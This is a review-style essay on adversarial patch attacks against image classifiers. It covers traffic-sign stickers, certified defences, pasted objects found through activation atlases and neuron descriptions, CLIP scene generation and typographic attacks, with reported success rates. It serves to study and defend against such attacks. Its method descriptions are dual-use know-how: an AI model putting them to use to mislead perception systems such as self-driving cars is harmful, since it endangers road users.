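Much of the work on physical patches concerns traffic signs, because a sticker on a sign could mislead a self-driving car. In these experiments the source class and the wrong answer are usually both signs, often because the classifier has only sign classes. No patch could make such a classifier label a stop sign as a toaster.

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a dataset with 58 classes of prohibition, warning and indication signs. Most earlier stickers covered the number or symbol in the middle of a sign, where a driver would notice them. Ji and colleagues instead computed a thin ring that follows the sign's outer edge and covers less than 10% of the image on average. Their program lowers the classifier's score for the correct sign, while other terms in the objective keep the ring's colours and texture close to the surroundings.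 It also averages over random rotations, sizes and brightness levels so that the ring can still work when photographed.

On 265 test images from 53 of the classes, the best success rates on four networks ranged from 80% to 92%. The team also printed patched signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The network used to compute the rings misclassified 78.3% of these photographs, and the other three misclassified between 43% and 52%.

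This attack is untargeted, so it has no source and target pairs. It succeeds whether the network classifies a prohibition sign as a different prohibition sign or as a warning sign. The clearest pair in this line of work is still from 2017, when Eykholt and colleagues caused a stop sign to be classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a target they had chosen in advance.

Traffic signs also show that confusing two similar classes can do more harm than confusing two unrelated ones. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign could kill someone, while mistaking a violin for a school bus would usually do no damage. Researchers concerned with road safety therefore have little reason to look for errors between unrelated classes.

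### Why untargeted results leave the question open

Pintor and colleagues compared eleven earlier patch attacks and marked ten as able to target a chosen class, so a lack of targeted attacks is not the main reason that evidence about unrelated classes is scarce. One of the ten, DT-Patch by Benz and co-workers, redirects images from certain source classes to a different label and leaves the network's other predictions unchanged. Researchers running this kind of experiment have to specify the source classes as well as the targets, which is the information needed to tell whether the classes are related.

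Attacks designed to be inconspicuous are more often untargeted. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, explain that reaching a particular class tends to require larger changes, which are easier to see. Their method starts from the pixels already in the image and searches for a region that influences the network's prediction and has enough texture to hide the changes. They report targeted success rates competitive with more visible patches. However, the method computes a new patch for each image, so this is a weaker result than the same success with a universal patch.

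Studies of defences ignore the target class for a different reason, which is that they count any wrong label as a failure. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) attacked a transformer with LaVAN patches, which aim for a particular class. Its main result is that the defended network still classified 46.3% of images correctly with four patches in the corners, each covering 1% of the picture. The accuracy figure would be the same whether the remaining images were classified as the attacker's target or as a class similar to the correct one.

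*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) introduces patches as a way to cause targeted misclassification, but its formal definition counts any change of label. It also tests the defence only on images that the attack has already caused the network to misclassify, so the undefended network's accuracy is 0% by construction. The dataset, Imagenette, contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, such as "golf ball" and "garbage truck". If the classifier could choose only among those ten, most errors would be between dissimilar classes, so even an untargeted result would be informative. That inference fails when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are available, because the wrong label may be a similar class.

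*Vision Transformers* (2025) uses an even narrower measure, counting an attack as successful when the network fails to report "person" for a picture of a person. It tested whether patches designed against convolutional networks also work on transformers, and found success rates from 40.04% to over 99%, depending on the transformer. Patches can therefore transfer quite well to some transformers, in contrast to the weak results with ImageNet-Patch, but this measure does not show which class replaces "person".

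No general formula converts these untargeted results into targeted success rates. With LaVAN patches computed for individual images, 98% of attacks removed the original answer and 91% reached the target. With ImageNet-Patch images and adversarially trained networks, the loss of accuracy was at least 25 times the targeted success rate. For an unfamiliar combination of patch and network, the ratio of untargeted to targeted success could lie anywhere between these extremes.

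### What a certified defence rules out

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers all attacks of a certain kind, while most defences come only with evidence that they stopped particular attacks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual conditions, in which the attacker may replace the pixels in one square region of limited size, anywhere in the image, with any others, and any wrong label counts as harm.

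Since the content is unrestricted, the proof covers pasted natural objects, such as a photograph of a baseball, as well as optimised patterns, as long as they fit inside the region. It applies to errors between related classes and between unrelated ones.

The proofs typically use masking. If a blank square completely covers the patch, the result is identical to the unpatched picture with the same mask. The defence PatchCleanser applies masks in two rounds, using a set arranged so that at least one mask covers the patch wherever it is. If the classifier labels the unpatched picture correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the permitted size can change the defence's final label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check.

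*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser, used with a vision transformer on ImageNet, had an accuracy of 83.9% on unpatched images and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against patches covering 2% of the image. For that 62.1% of images, no pasted object that small, of any kind, could have caused an error. The other 21.8% that the defence classified correctly have no such guarantee, though a working patch may not exist for each of them.

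The guarantee also holds only up to the stated patch size. The natural patches in Casper and colleagues' 2022 experiments covered about 15% of the picture, or a square roughly 87 pixels wide in a 224-by-224 image. According to Lyu and colleagues, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to nearly zero as the patch grows from 30 to 130 pixels wide. A certificate for 2% patches therefore rules out a copy-paste attack with a very small object, but gives no guarantee against the larger objects that experimenters have usually pasted.

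## A baseball pasted beside a grey whale, 2019

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues at Google and OpenAI mapped the inside of an ImageNet network, mainly to get an overview of what it had learned. They found a few odd associations between objects and classes in the map, and tested them by pasting in pictures of a locomotive, a baseball and some noodles.

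### How the atlas works

The network was InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Like other convolutional networks, it applies the same neurons to many overlapping regions of a picture. For each region, the outputs of one layer's neurons form a list of several hundred numbers, called an activation vector. Later layers receive only these vectors, so they respond in nearly the same way to regions with similar vectors, even if the regions look quite different to a person.

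Carter and colleagues built their map of these vectors in four steps:

1. They ran a million random training images through the network and kept the activation vector from one random location in each, avoiding the edges.
2. They used UMAP, an algorithm that flattens high-dimensional data while trying to keep similar points together, to give every vector a position on a plane.
3. They laid a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors inside each cell.
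4. For each average, they computed a small picture that would make the network produce roughly that vector.

The last step resembles the optimisation behind the toaster patch, except that it aims at a pattern of activations instead of a class. If $v$ is the average vector and $h$ is the vector that the current picture produces, the program adjusts the pixels to increase

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert)^{n}}$$

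This is the dot product of the two vectors multiplied by the $n$th power of the cosine of the angle between them, so it gives more weight to the right mixture of neurons than to how strongly they activate. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) reused the method with a power of 4 and shifted, rescaled and rotated the picture slightly at every step.

The atlas of a middle layer has a region of animal heads, followed by fur, then feet on various kinds of ground, then beaches and open water. Other regions contain fruit, people and printed text.

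To connect the map to the classifier's answers, Carter and colleagues estimated how much each activation vector contributes to the score $z_c$ of each class $c$:

$$a_c(h) = h \cdot \nabla_h z_c$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the class score rises with each neuron's activity. Multiplying each neuron's activity by its gradient and adding up the results gives their contribution to the score, called the attribution. The attribution is exact in the last layer before the class scores, where the relationship is linear, but only approximate in earlier layers.

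A feature can support several classes. In the middle layers, windows, cranes and water all support "fireboat", but windows support "streetcar" even more strongly. An attacker can exploit this, because an object that mainly supports its own class may also raise the score of another.

### From the map to three attacks

Carter and colleagues next compared pairs of related classes to see what distinguishes them. They kept activations that contributed a lot to either class, even when those activations supported a third class more. A stricter filter would have removed the baseball by keeping only activations whose strongest attribution was to one of the two classes. They then arranged the remaining activations along a horizontal axis by the difference between their attributions to the two classes. The pictures at the far ends show what most favours one class over the other, which is also what an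 attacker would want to paste in.

Carter and colleagues started with the classes "snorkel" and "scuba diver". The snorkel side showed clear tubes and some bird-like creatures. The scuba side showed shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic, whose strongest attribution was to "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks, so the researchers added a locomotive to a photograph of a snorkel. This pushed the network's answer towards "scuba diver".

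In a Google blog post also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter (2019) compares "grey whale" with "great white shark". The shark atlas contained the expected water and triangular fins, but also what looked like the seam of a baseball. In the last layer, the same activations supported many kinds of ball, "baseball" most strongly. When the team pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top answer changed to "great white shark".

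The third pair was "frying pan" and "wok", and the wok side of the atlas showed something like noodles, with a strong attribution to "carbonara". Adding a patch of noodles to a picture of a frying pan lowered the score of the original class less than the other two patches had. This was somewhat predictable from the atlas, because the noodles were nearer the middle of the comparison, where the difference in attribution is smaller.

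### Multi-use features

Carter and colleagues call the locomotive and baseball detectors "multi-use" features, meaning they respond to very different things that look alike. One detector seems to respond to both the red stitching on a baseball's white leather and the white teeth against pink flesh in a shark's open mouth.

The noodles probably work for another reason. Noodles don't look like a wok, but Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. In OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, two of the team describe the noodles as correlated with the correct answer without causing it. They find this the more interesting case because biased classifiers make a similar kind of error. This explanation also suggests a different remedy. Adding training pictures of noodles in frying pans might fix the association with woks, whereas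 a multi-use feature has to be made more specific.

One part of a network can also serve two purposes that have no visual resemblance. *Zoom In*, a later article about InceptionV1, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, though no shared feature explains this. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading some of them over neurons that mostly do something else. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next it spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly respond to dogs. This causes little trouble as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

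A copy-paste attack puts together things that rarely appear together. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, set out how an attacker could benefit. If the network represents each feature $i$ as a direction $v_i$ and the feature is present with strength $a_i$, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

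The sum is interference from all the other features. It would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, but that is impossible in an ImageNet network such as ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between directions to predict the best attack on small artificial networks. The predicted attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those found by ordinary optimisation, compared with about 0 for random changes.

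Unrelated features can overlap too, so superposition might let a pasted object push a classifier towards an unrelated class. But Stevinson and colleagues made small changes to the whole input instead of pasting in objects, so their work is a reason to look for such attacks but doesn't include an example.

### Why the size of the baseball matters

When the baseball was small, it changed the classifier's top answer from whale to "great white shark". *Shark or Baseball?*, a WIRED report on MacSurfer, compares its size to that of a postage stamp. As Carter and colleagues enlarged the baseball, the top answer became "baseball".

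A simple model shows why. In the last layer, where the relationship is linear, each location adds its own contribution to every class score. Suppose a picture consisting entirely of the whale scene would score 12 for "grey whale", 11 for "great white shark" and 0 for "baseball", and one consisting entirely of baseball would score 0, 9 and 20. If these invented scores mix in proportion to area, the results are:

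| Share covered by the baseball | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.4 | 10.9 | 1.0 | grey whale |
| 25% | 9.0 | 10.5 | 5.0 | great white shark |
| 60% | 4.8 | 9.8 | 12.0 | baseball |

The shark class never gets the most support from either part of the picture, but it is the only class that gets substantial support from both. With these numbers, it therefore wins, and the attack works, when the baseball covers between 10% and 50% of the picture.

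Now suppose the target were "school bus", and the baseball still gave it a score of 9, but the whale scene gave it only 1 instead of 11. The baseball would have to cover more than 55% of the picture for "school bus" to beat "grey whale", but less than about 8% for it to beat "baseball", so no size would work. Because the scene adds little to the score of an unrelated target, the pasted object would have to support that target about as strongly as it supports its own class.

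This account simplifies real networks. A detector that responds to stitching of one size may not respond when the ball is twice as large, and locations near the edge of the patch take in parts of both pictures. Still, the locomotive had much the same effect as the baseball. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases*, "scuba diver" was still among the top five answers when the locomotive was enlarged to nearly half the size of the picture.

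Computed patches don't have this upper limit, because their optimisation also suppresses competing classes. A baseball always remains a good example of a baseball.

### Ten patches on 1,000 images

In a larger test, Carter and colleagues pasted ten patches for each pair, including the one from the example, into 1,000 training images of the source class. With the patches added, the classifier labeled about 2 in 5 images as the target class. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size raised this to about 1 in 2.

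That increase is small. If the best corner was picked separately for each picture, four independent attempts with a 40% chance each would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. So when a patch failed in one corner of a picture, it seems mostly to have failed in the others too.

The choice of patch mattered more. OpenAI reports success rates of 45% for noodles in a corner and up to 93% for some patches based on shared detectors. The overall rate was about 40%, so other patches must have done considerably worse.

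The team also compared each attack with a patch of random noise, to check that the attack wasn't just hiding evidence for the source class. But this control can't show that the baseball's stitching is responsible for the effect. A plain white ball would have been a good test of that.

Olah, one of the team, told WIRED that interpretability researchers often worry about fooling themselves, because people tend to see familiar concepts in ambiguous pictures. Pasting in a real baseball is a reasonable safeguard because the guess could have failed, as some others did. Carter and colleagues caution that for many pictures in the atlas, pasting in a matching object has little or no effect, and that not every pair of classes yields a patch. They tested only InceptionV1, and they describe computed adversarial patches as far more effective. Olah didn't expect saboteurs to use baseballs when they could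 generate a patch automatically. Casper and colleagues later used an automated search to find working photographs for all three pairs.

### How close the classes were

The source and target classes were similar in every pair. Frying pans and woks are both pans. Snorkels and scuba divers appear in the same underwater scenes. WordNet puts the whale and the shark in separate groups, mammals and fish, but in photographs both can appear as a dark fin above the water. The WIRED reporter looked at the team's picture of a fin and wouldn't guess which animal it belonged to.

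The attacks are less strange than the pasted objects make them seem, because each one moves the classifier's answer only to a neighbouring class. A baseball has nothing to do with sharks, nor a steam locomotive with scuba diving, and noodles are related to woks only because people cook noodles in them.

Carter and colleagues chose related classes to see how the network distinguishes similar things, so their results can't show that pasted objects fail between unrelated classes. To make InceptionV1 label the whale a school bus, they would have needed an object that raised the score for "school bus" above the scores for both "grey whale" and the object's own class. Comparing whales with sharks could not have revealed such an object.

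## Pasting objects chosen from descriptions of single neurons, 2020 to 2024

*Activation Atlas* found the baseball by looking at pictures of a network's internal features and guessing which objects they resembled. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced much of the guessing with a program that searches for a short description of each neuron. An attacker can then look for a neuron whose description includes something that doesn't belong.

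### A logical formula for each neuron

Mu and Andreas studied a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of scenes such as "corridor" and "swimming hole". The network's last convolutional layer has 512 neurons. To find out what each one responds to, they used a second set of pictures with a label for every pixel. These labels cover 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours and whole scenes.

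For each neuron $n$, the program marks the 0.5% of pixel positions, across all the pictures, where the neuron is most active. It then compares the marked area $M_n$ with the area $C$ that a concept covers:

$$\text{IoU}(n, C) = \frac{|M_n \cap C|}{|M_n \cup C|}$$

This score, "intersection over union", is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, "water" covers 400, and 80 pixels are in both. The union is 420 pixels, so the score is 80/420, or about 0.19. Now suppose 250 of the water pixels are blue and the neuron is active on none of them. The formula "water AND NOT blue" covers 150 pixels but still overlaps the neuron's area on 80, so the score rises to 80/170, or about 0.47. These numbers are invented, but one of the 512 neurons did get the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

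There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the program starts with single concepts. It extends the ten best by adding another concept with AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts. The longer formulas can correct a misleading label. For example, the best one-concept description of one neuron was "bullring", but the ten-concept formula showed that the neuron responded to sports grounds, including tennis courts and baseball fields but not football fields.

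The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to only 0.099 with ten, so a typical formula still misses much of what the neuron does. Mu and Andreas also read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 69% of the neurons had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

Some of the meaningful combinations join objects that seem unrelated. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes sense only because all three have vertical rails. The labels didn't include "vertical rails", so the program listed things that have them. A list like this is more useful to an attacker than the label "vertical rails" would be, because it suggests what to paste.

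### From a neuron to an attack

A description alone doesn't show which class a neuron supports. For that, Mu and Andreas used the network's last step, where each class score is a weighted sum of the activities $r_n$ of the neurons they had described:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_n w_{c,n}\, r_n$$

Here $b_c$ is a constant, and the connection weight $w_{c,n}$ is how much the score of class $c$ rises when neuron $n$ becomes one unit more active. To attack a class, they looked at the neurons with the largest weights for it and picked one whose formula contained an object unrelated to the class. They then pasted that object into a picture of another scene. The object will also activate other neurons, some of which may support other classes, so the weight only suggests an attack, which still has to be tested.

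Mu and Andreas called the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples, to distinguish them from attacks that change an image imperceptibly. They compare them to the earlier atlas attacks, which had no such name. Four of their examples are:

| Source class | Change to the picture | Target class | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | pasted igloo | clean room | Worked at most sizes and positions, but only on the network they had studied |
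| street | pasted cradle | fire escape | Less reliable when the size and position varied |
| forest path | pasted laundry machines | viaduct | Sometimes gave "aqueduct" instead |
| swimming hole | water recoloured blue | grotto | Also worked on several other networks |

Pasting in an igloo works because a neuron that supports "clean room", a dust-free room for laboratory or factory work, also responds to ice and igloos. The swimming hole attack changes the color of the water instead of pasting in an object. The neuron that supports "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue, so turning the water blue removes that support, and the classifier answers "grotto" instead.

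Mu and Andreas tried their examples on three other networks trained on Places365: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. The recoloured water changed the answer on many of the models, which suggests that the association comes from the training photographs, perhaps because swimming holes in them tend to have green or brown water. The igloo fooled only the original ResNet-18, so Mu and Andreas attributed it to a quirk of that network. The noodles and the baseball from 2019 may also differ in whether they work on other networks, but nobody tested them on a second network in that study.

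They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. When the object was too small, the classifier's answer usually didn't change. Above that size, the igloo worked quite reliably and the cradle less so. Some versions of the laundry attack produced "aqueduct" rather than "viaduct". These would be failures under a strict count, but they still count as attacks between unrelated classes, because an aqueduct is as unrelated to a forest path as a viaduct is.

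The classes in most of these pairs are fairly similar. A corridor and a clean room are both interiors, fire escapes hang on buildings along streets, and swimming holes and grottoes both contain water. The forest path is the best candidate for an attack between unrelated classes, since it shares little with a viaduct except being outdoors. Mu and Andreas demonstrated each attack on only one picture, though, and give no success rate for other pictures of the same scene. Their examples show that a formula can lead to a working attack, but not how many formulas fail to or how often the laundry machines would work on other forest paths.

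### Animals, vehicles and an "amphibian"

The formulas need a fixed list of concepts, which is an obvious weakness. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann, Andreas and colleagues, 2022) removed this need with MILAN, a method that describes neurons in ordinary English.

It begins with the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, and marks the regions responsible. A captioning model then proposes descriptions of what those regions have in common. Hernandez and colleagues trained this model on descriptions that people had written for about 20,000 neurons, with three people describing each one. From the proposals, MILAN picks the description $d$ with the highest value of

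$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of marked regions. The first term favours descriptions that a person would probably give for these regions. The second penalises phrases that people use for almost any neuron, such as "objects". On the networks in their comparison, the resulting descriptions agreed with human ones much better than the logical formulas did.

To find neurons that respond to unrelated things in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the team measured how far apart in meaning the words in each neuron's description were. One high-scoring neuron had a description that mentioned both animals and vehicles. Its connection weights strongly influenced three classes, "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep".

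Hernandez and colleagues then picked three ImageNet validation images without animals or vehicles, and a separate set of images with them. They cut the central object out of an image in the second set and pasted it into one from the first. In the case they explain in the text, they pasted in a military vehicle, such as a half track, which has wheels at the front and tracks at the back. The network's prediction changed to "amphibian".

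They describe this label as "completely unrelated to the pasted object" and call "amphibian" an animal-related class. If that were right, the result would be remarkable, because a vehicle would have made a network predict a frog or a newt in a picture that contains neither.

But the "amphibian" class in this experiment is for vehicles that travel on both land and water, many of which are military. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* and ImageNet's own list for its 2011 challenge both give the class's full name as "amphibian, amphibious vehicle". The list also includes "half track" and "jeep". ImageNet has no general class for amphibian animals, but it has eight separate classes for them, including "bullfrog", "tree frog" and "axolotl".

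The network therefore classified the half track as a slightly different kind of vehicle. This is an ordinary confusion between similar classes, close to the trivial case of pasting in the target itself. The source image contained no vehicle, so the source and target classes were unrelated, but the half track's resemblance to the target is enough to explain the new answer. The filter that Casper and colleagues used in 2022 would probably have excluded the half track for looking too much like the target.

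With "amphibian" correctly read as a vehicle, two of the three classes the neuron strongly influences are vehicles ("amphibian" and "jeep") and one is an animal ("hermit crab"). The neuron may still respond to animals as well, as its description suggests.

The other two classes need separate judgments, and these depend on what went into the picture:

- **Hermit crab.** This class really is an animal. A pasted vehicle that produced this answer would be good evidence of a crossing between unrelated classes, because neither the source image nor the pasted object would resemble the target. A pasted crab or other shelled animal would be much less surprising.
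- **Jeep.** Here it is the other way round. An animal that produced "jeep" would be a striking result, while a military vehicle that did so would be no better evidence than the half track.

Hernandez and colleagues describe pasting in one kind of object named in a neuron's description to make the classifier predict a class of another kind named there. If they followed this method strictly, the pasted object would be a vehicle in the "hermit crab" example and an animal in the "jeep" example. But they believed they had followed it with the half track too, so we can't judge how strong the other two examples are as evidence from the stated method alone.

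Each of these examples involves only one picture. Casper and colleagues note that the attacks weren't universal within a source class, and they used the same single pictures when they later reproduced the attacks automatically. The MILAN team selected the neuron automatically from MILAN's descriptions, but they chose the pictures and objects themselves and didn't report how many combinations they tried.

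Hernandez and colleagues found that removing neurons whose descriptions mixed very different concepts reduced the network's accuracy much less than removing randomly chosen neurons. This is indirect evidence that such neurons matter less than the examples might suggest. It fits the idea that they are a side effect of how the network stores information, but a neuron that is unimportant for ordinary pictures can still be useful to an attacker.

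### Whole scenes generated to fool CLIP

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt automated much more of the process and reported results on hundreds of images. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions. It converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, and training brings matching pairs close together. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the phrase closest to the picture.

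The version they studied is a vision transformer, in which most neurons have little direct effect on the output. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore traced each neuron's influence through the attention layers that follow it, where the network combines information from different parts of the picture. They found that this influence is significant for fewer than 2% of images, and that it pushes the output in roughly one direction, $r_n$. Because pictures and text share the same space, they could approximate that direction as a weighted sum of words:

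$$r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_{n,j}\, T(t_j)$$

Here $T(t_j)$ is CLIP's representation of the word $t_j$, and most of the weights $\gamma_{n,j}$ are zero. For one neuron, the leading words included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet". Pasting a ship into an image might therefore push CLIP's answer towards a car.

To attack a pair of classes, they started from the direction that separates them, $v = T(\text{target}) - T(\text{source})$. They then did the following:

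1. They selected the 100 neurons, from three late layers, whose directions lined up most closely with $v$ or its opposite.
2. They gave each word a score, $\sum_n \gamma_{n,j}\,(v \cdot r_n)$, which is high if the word has a large weight in neurons that push towards the target. They kept the top 25 words after removing synonyms of the target.
3. They asked a language model, LLaMA 3, to write image descriptions that contained the source class and as many of these words as possible, without mentioning the target.
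4. An image generator, DeepFloyd IF, turned ten of the descriptions into ten pictures each.
5. They removed by hand any picture that showed the target or failed to show the source.

CLIP then classified each picture as one of the two classes. The team ran everything three times for each of five pairs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP and, for the main method, the standard deviation across the three runs.

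| Source and target | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog to deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 (± 0.5) |
| bird to frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 (± 4.5) |
| ship to automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 (± 4.5) |
| ship to truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 (± 0.9) |
| horse to automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 (± 1.9) |

The first baseline repeats the process with 100 random neurons. The resulting pictures almost never fooled CLIP, so a generated picture being strange is not enough by itself. The second baseline chooses words by a neuron's overall effect on the output, which is harder to interpret because other neurons can compensate for a missing one. The third doesn't use neurons and chooses the words whose representations are closest to $v$.

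The main method had the highest average for every pair, but some of the differences are small. For horse to automobile, it beat the indirect-effect baseline by 2.5 pictures out of 100. The baseline's standard deviation was 3.7, and with only three runs the difference is about as large as its standard error. The evidence that the chosen words matter is much stronger for dog to deer.

Horse to automobile is the only one of the five pairs that is clearly unrelated. The others match two animals (dogs and deer, birds and frogs) or two vehicles (ships with trucks or automobiles). Horse to automobile also had the lowest success rate, but the two ship pairs were barely more successful, and five pairs are too few to establish a trend. Still, the result shows that the method can occasionally work between unrelated classes.

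That crossing is much easier with only two classes than it would be on ImageNet. In the earlier invented example of the whale, no size of baseball could produce "school bus", because either "grey whale" or "baseball" always scored higher. If "grey whale" and "school bus" were the only possible answers, a baseball covering 60% of the picture would be enough. Similarly, when a generated picture shows a horse surrounded by objects that CLIP associates with cars, "automobile" has to score higher than "horse", but it doesn't have to score higher than the names of those objects. A 1,000-class version of the test would probably have fewer successes.

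These pictures also aren't copy-paste attacks, because the generator draws the whole scene. Pasting an object into a photograph leaves the rest of it unchanged, so the experimenter can compare the classifier's answers before and after. The generated pictures have no original to compare against. The chosen words can change the background, the lighting and the way the generator draws the horse, any of which might contribute to the error. Gandelsman and colleagues made heatmaps for some of the pictures, in which the added objects contributed most to the wrong answer. That supports their explanation, but cutting out the objects and pasting them into ordinary photographs of horses would test it directly.

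## Written words as patches on CLIP and later models

A typographic attack involves writing a word on the picture. It is simpler and can work far more often than the method of Gandelsman and colleagues, who needed a language model, an image generator and a list of neurons to make CLIP mistake a few horses for automobiles. The source and target classes can be unrelated, but the word usually names the target, so it is debatable how much a success shows.

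### Why a word in the picture changes the answer

As a classifier, CLIP picks the class whose phrase best matches the picture. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the score of class $c$ as

$$z_c = \frac{x^{\top} W\, t_c}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert t_c \rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the vector of neuron activations near the end of CLIP's image encoder, $t_c$ is the representation of the class phrase, and $W$ is a matrix of learned weights connecting the two. For a given phrase, $W t_c$ contains one weight per neuron. These act like the weights into a class unit of an ordinary ImageNet network, except that they come from a phrase instead of labelled pictures.

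Many of these neurons respond to one concept in several forms. For example, one neuron responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". If a class phrase gives that neuron a large weight, a picture of the word raises the class's score, just as a picture of the animal does.

The training data probably explains this. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and captions from the internet. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) points out that such captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so reading those words is an easy way to match a picture to its caption. Models have many chances to learn this, since about half the images in LAION-2B, a similar public dataset, contain text.

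A written word also avoids a limitation of pasted objects such as the baseball, which support their own class more than the target class. A note with "iPod" written on it supports the "iPod" class most, and ImageNet has no class for handwritten notes that the model could predict instead.

### The apple, the meerkat and the piggy bank

Goh and colleagues began by mislabelling household objects. In the best-known case, they put a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and the classifier's answer changed to "iPod".

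They then automated the attack by printing a word at the same eight positions on any picture. With "iPod" printed over a meerkat, the classifier gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. With "pizza" printed over a chihuahua, it gave "pizza" 83.7%. The chihuahua was a fairly easy case, because on the clean picture the classifier had given "Chihuahua" only 17.5% and much of the rest to other dog breeds.

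The text doesn't have to name the target class. OpenAI describes a "finance neuron" that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Printing dollar signs over an image of a poodle made the classifier classify it as a piggy bank.

Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks work on 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. They counted a success when the target became the top answer and had not been before. The results below are for a linear probe, a final layer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures and used in place of the class phrases.

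| Target class | Text | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks had a 97% success rate. Goh and colleagues consider this competitive with the toaster patch, though the two were tested on different models. The share of pixels counts only the letters, which are scattered over the whole picture. The automated attack is therefore not a patch in the strict sense of one confined region, unlike a handwritten note on an apple.

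The article doesn't describe the 1,000 images as a random sample, but this hardly affects the "trash" result. By the rough calculation used for the toaster patch, the attack must still have worked on about 95% of the images unrelated to waste containers. The same calculation gives about 29% for "piggy bank". The "meow" result is less clear, because about 40% of ImageNet's classes are animals, and images of animals could in principle account for most of the successes.

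### Which words work

These rates come from words that Goh and colleagues had selected. They found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that respond strongly to particular text. They found others, including "rifle", "pizza", "radio" and "library", by trying the short ImageNet class names and keeping those that worked well.

Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, tested words without that selection. They printed each of the 579 one-word ImageNet class names on 30,940 validation images, producing nearly 18 million attacked images. They attacked OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, which had classified all the original images correctly.

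Success varied widely from word to word. Wang and colleagues call a word "highly effective" if it made the model predict that word's class on more than 20% of images, and "minimally effective" if it did so on fewer than 5%. Rates above 90% are therefore far from typical for this model.

Wang and colleagues also found that words succeeded more often when CLIP's representations of the word and the picture were more similar before the attack. This held for strong, moderate and weak words. When they gave every picture a different word, choosing the words by similarity improved the success rate by 21% over choosing them at random, counting any wrong answer as a success. Typographic attacks can therefore work between unrelated classes, but they work better between classes that the model already represents as similar. Wang and colleagues note that this similarity need not match similarity of meaning.

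Written words can also correct CLIP's mistakes. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort added a sticker with the name of the correct class to every test picture in CIFAR-10, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. But a barely visible change to the pixels still overrode the sticker, and CLIP confidently classified a frog labelled "FROG" as an automobile. Adding a new sticker changed the answer back. Fort could repeat this cycle, with the latest attack determining the answer.

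### The reply that better wording solves it

Some researchers doubt that CLIP is making a mistake. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah points out that the test requires CLIP to complete a caption with exactly one class name. The picture contains an apple and a note with the word "iPod" on it, but no class name covers both. Shah therefore advises against saying that CLIP "thinks it is looking at an iPod".

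The remedy is to give CLIP a better description to choose from, such as "an apple with a note saying iPod". The writer Gwern Branwen replied to Shah with links to demonstrations in which better wording greatly reduced the effect. He argued that these are attacks only in a very generous sense, because CLIP can tell the difference when the options include an accurate description.

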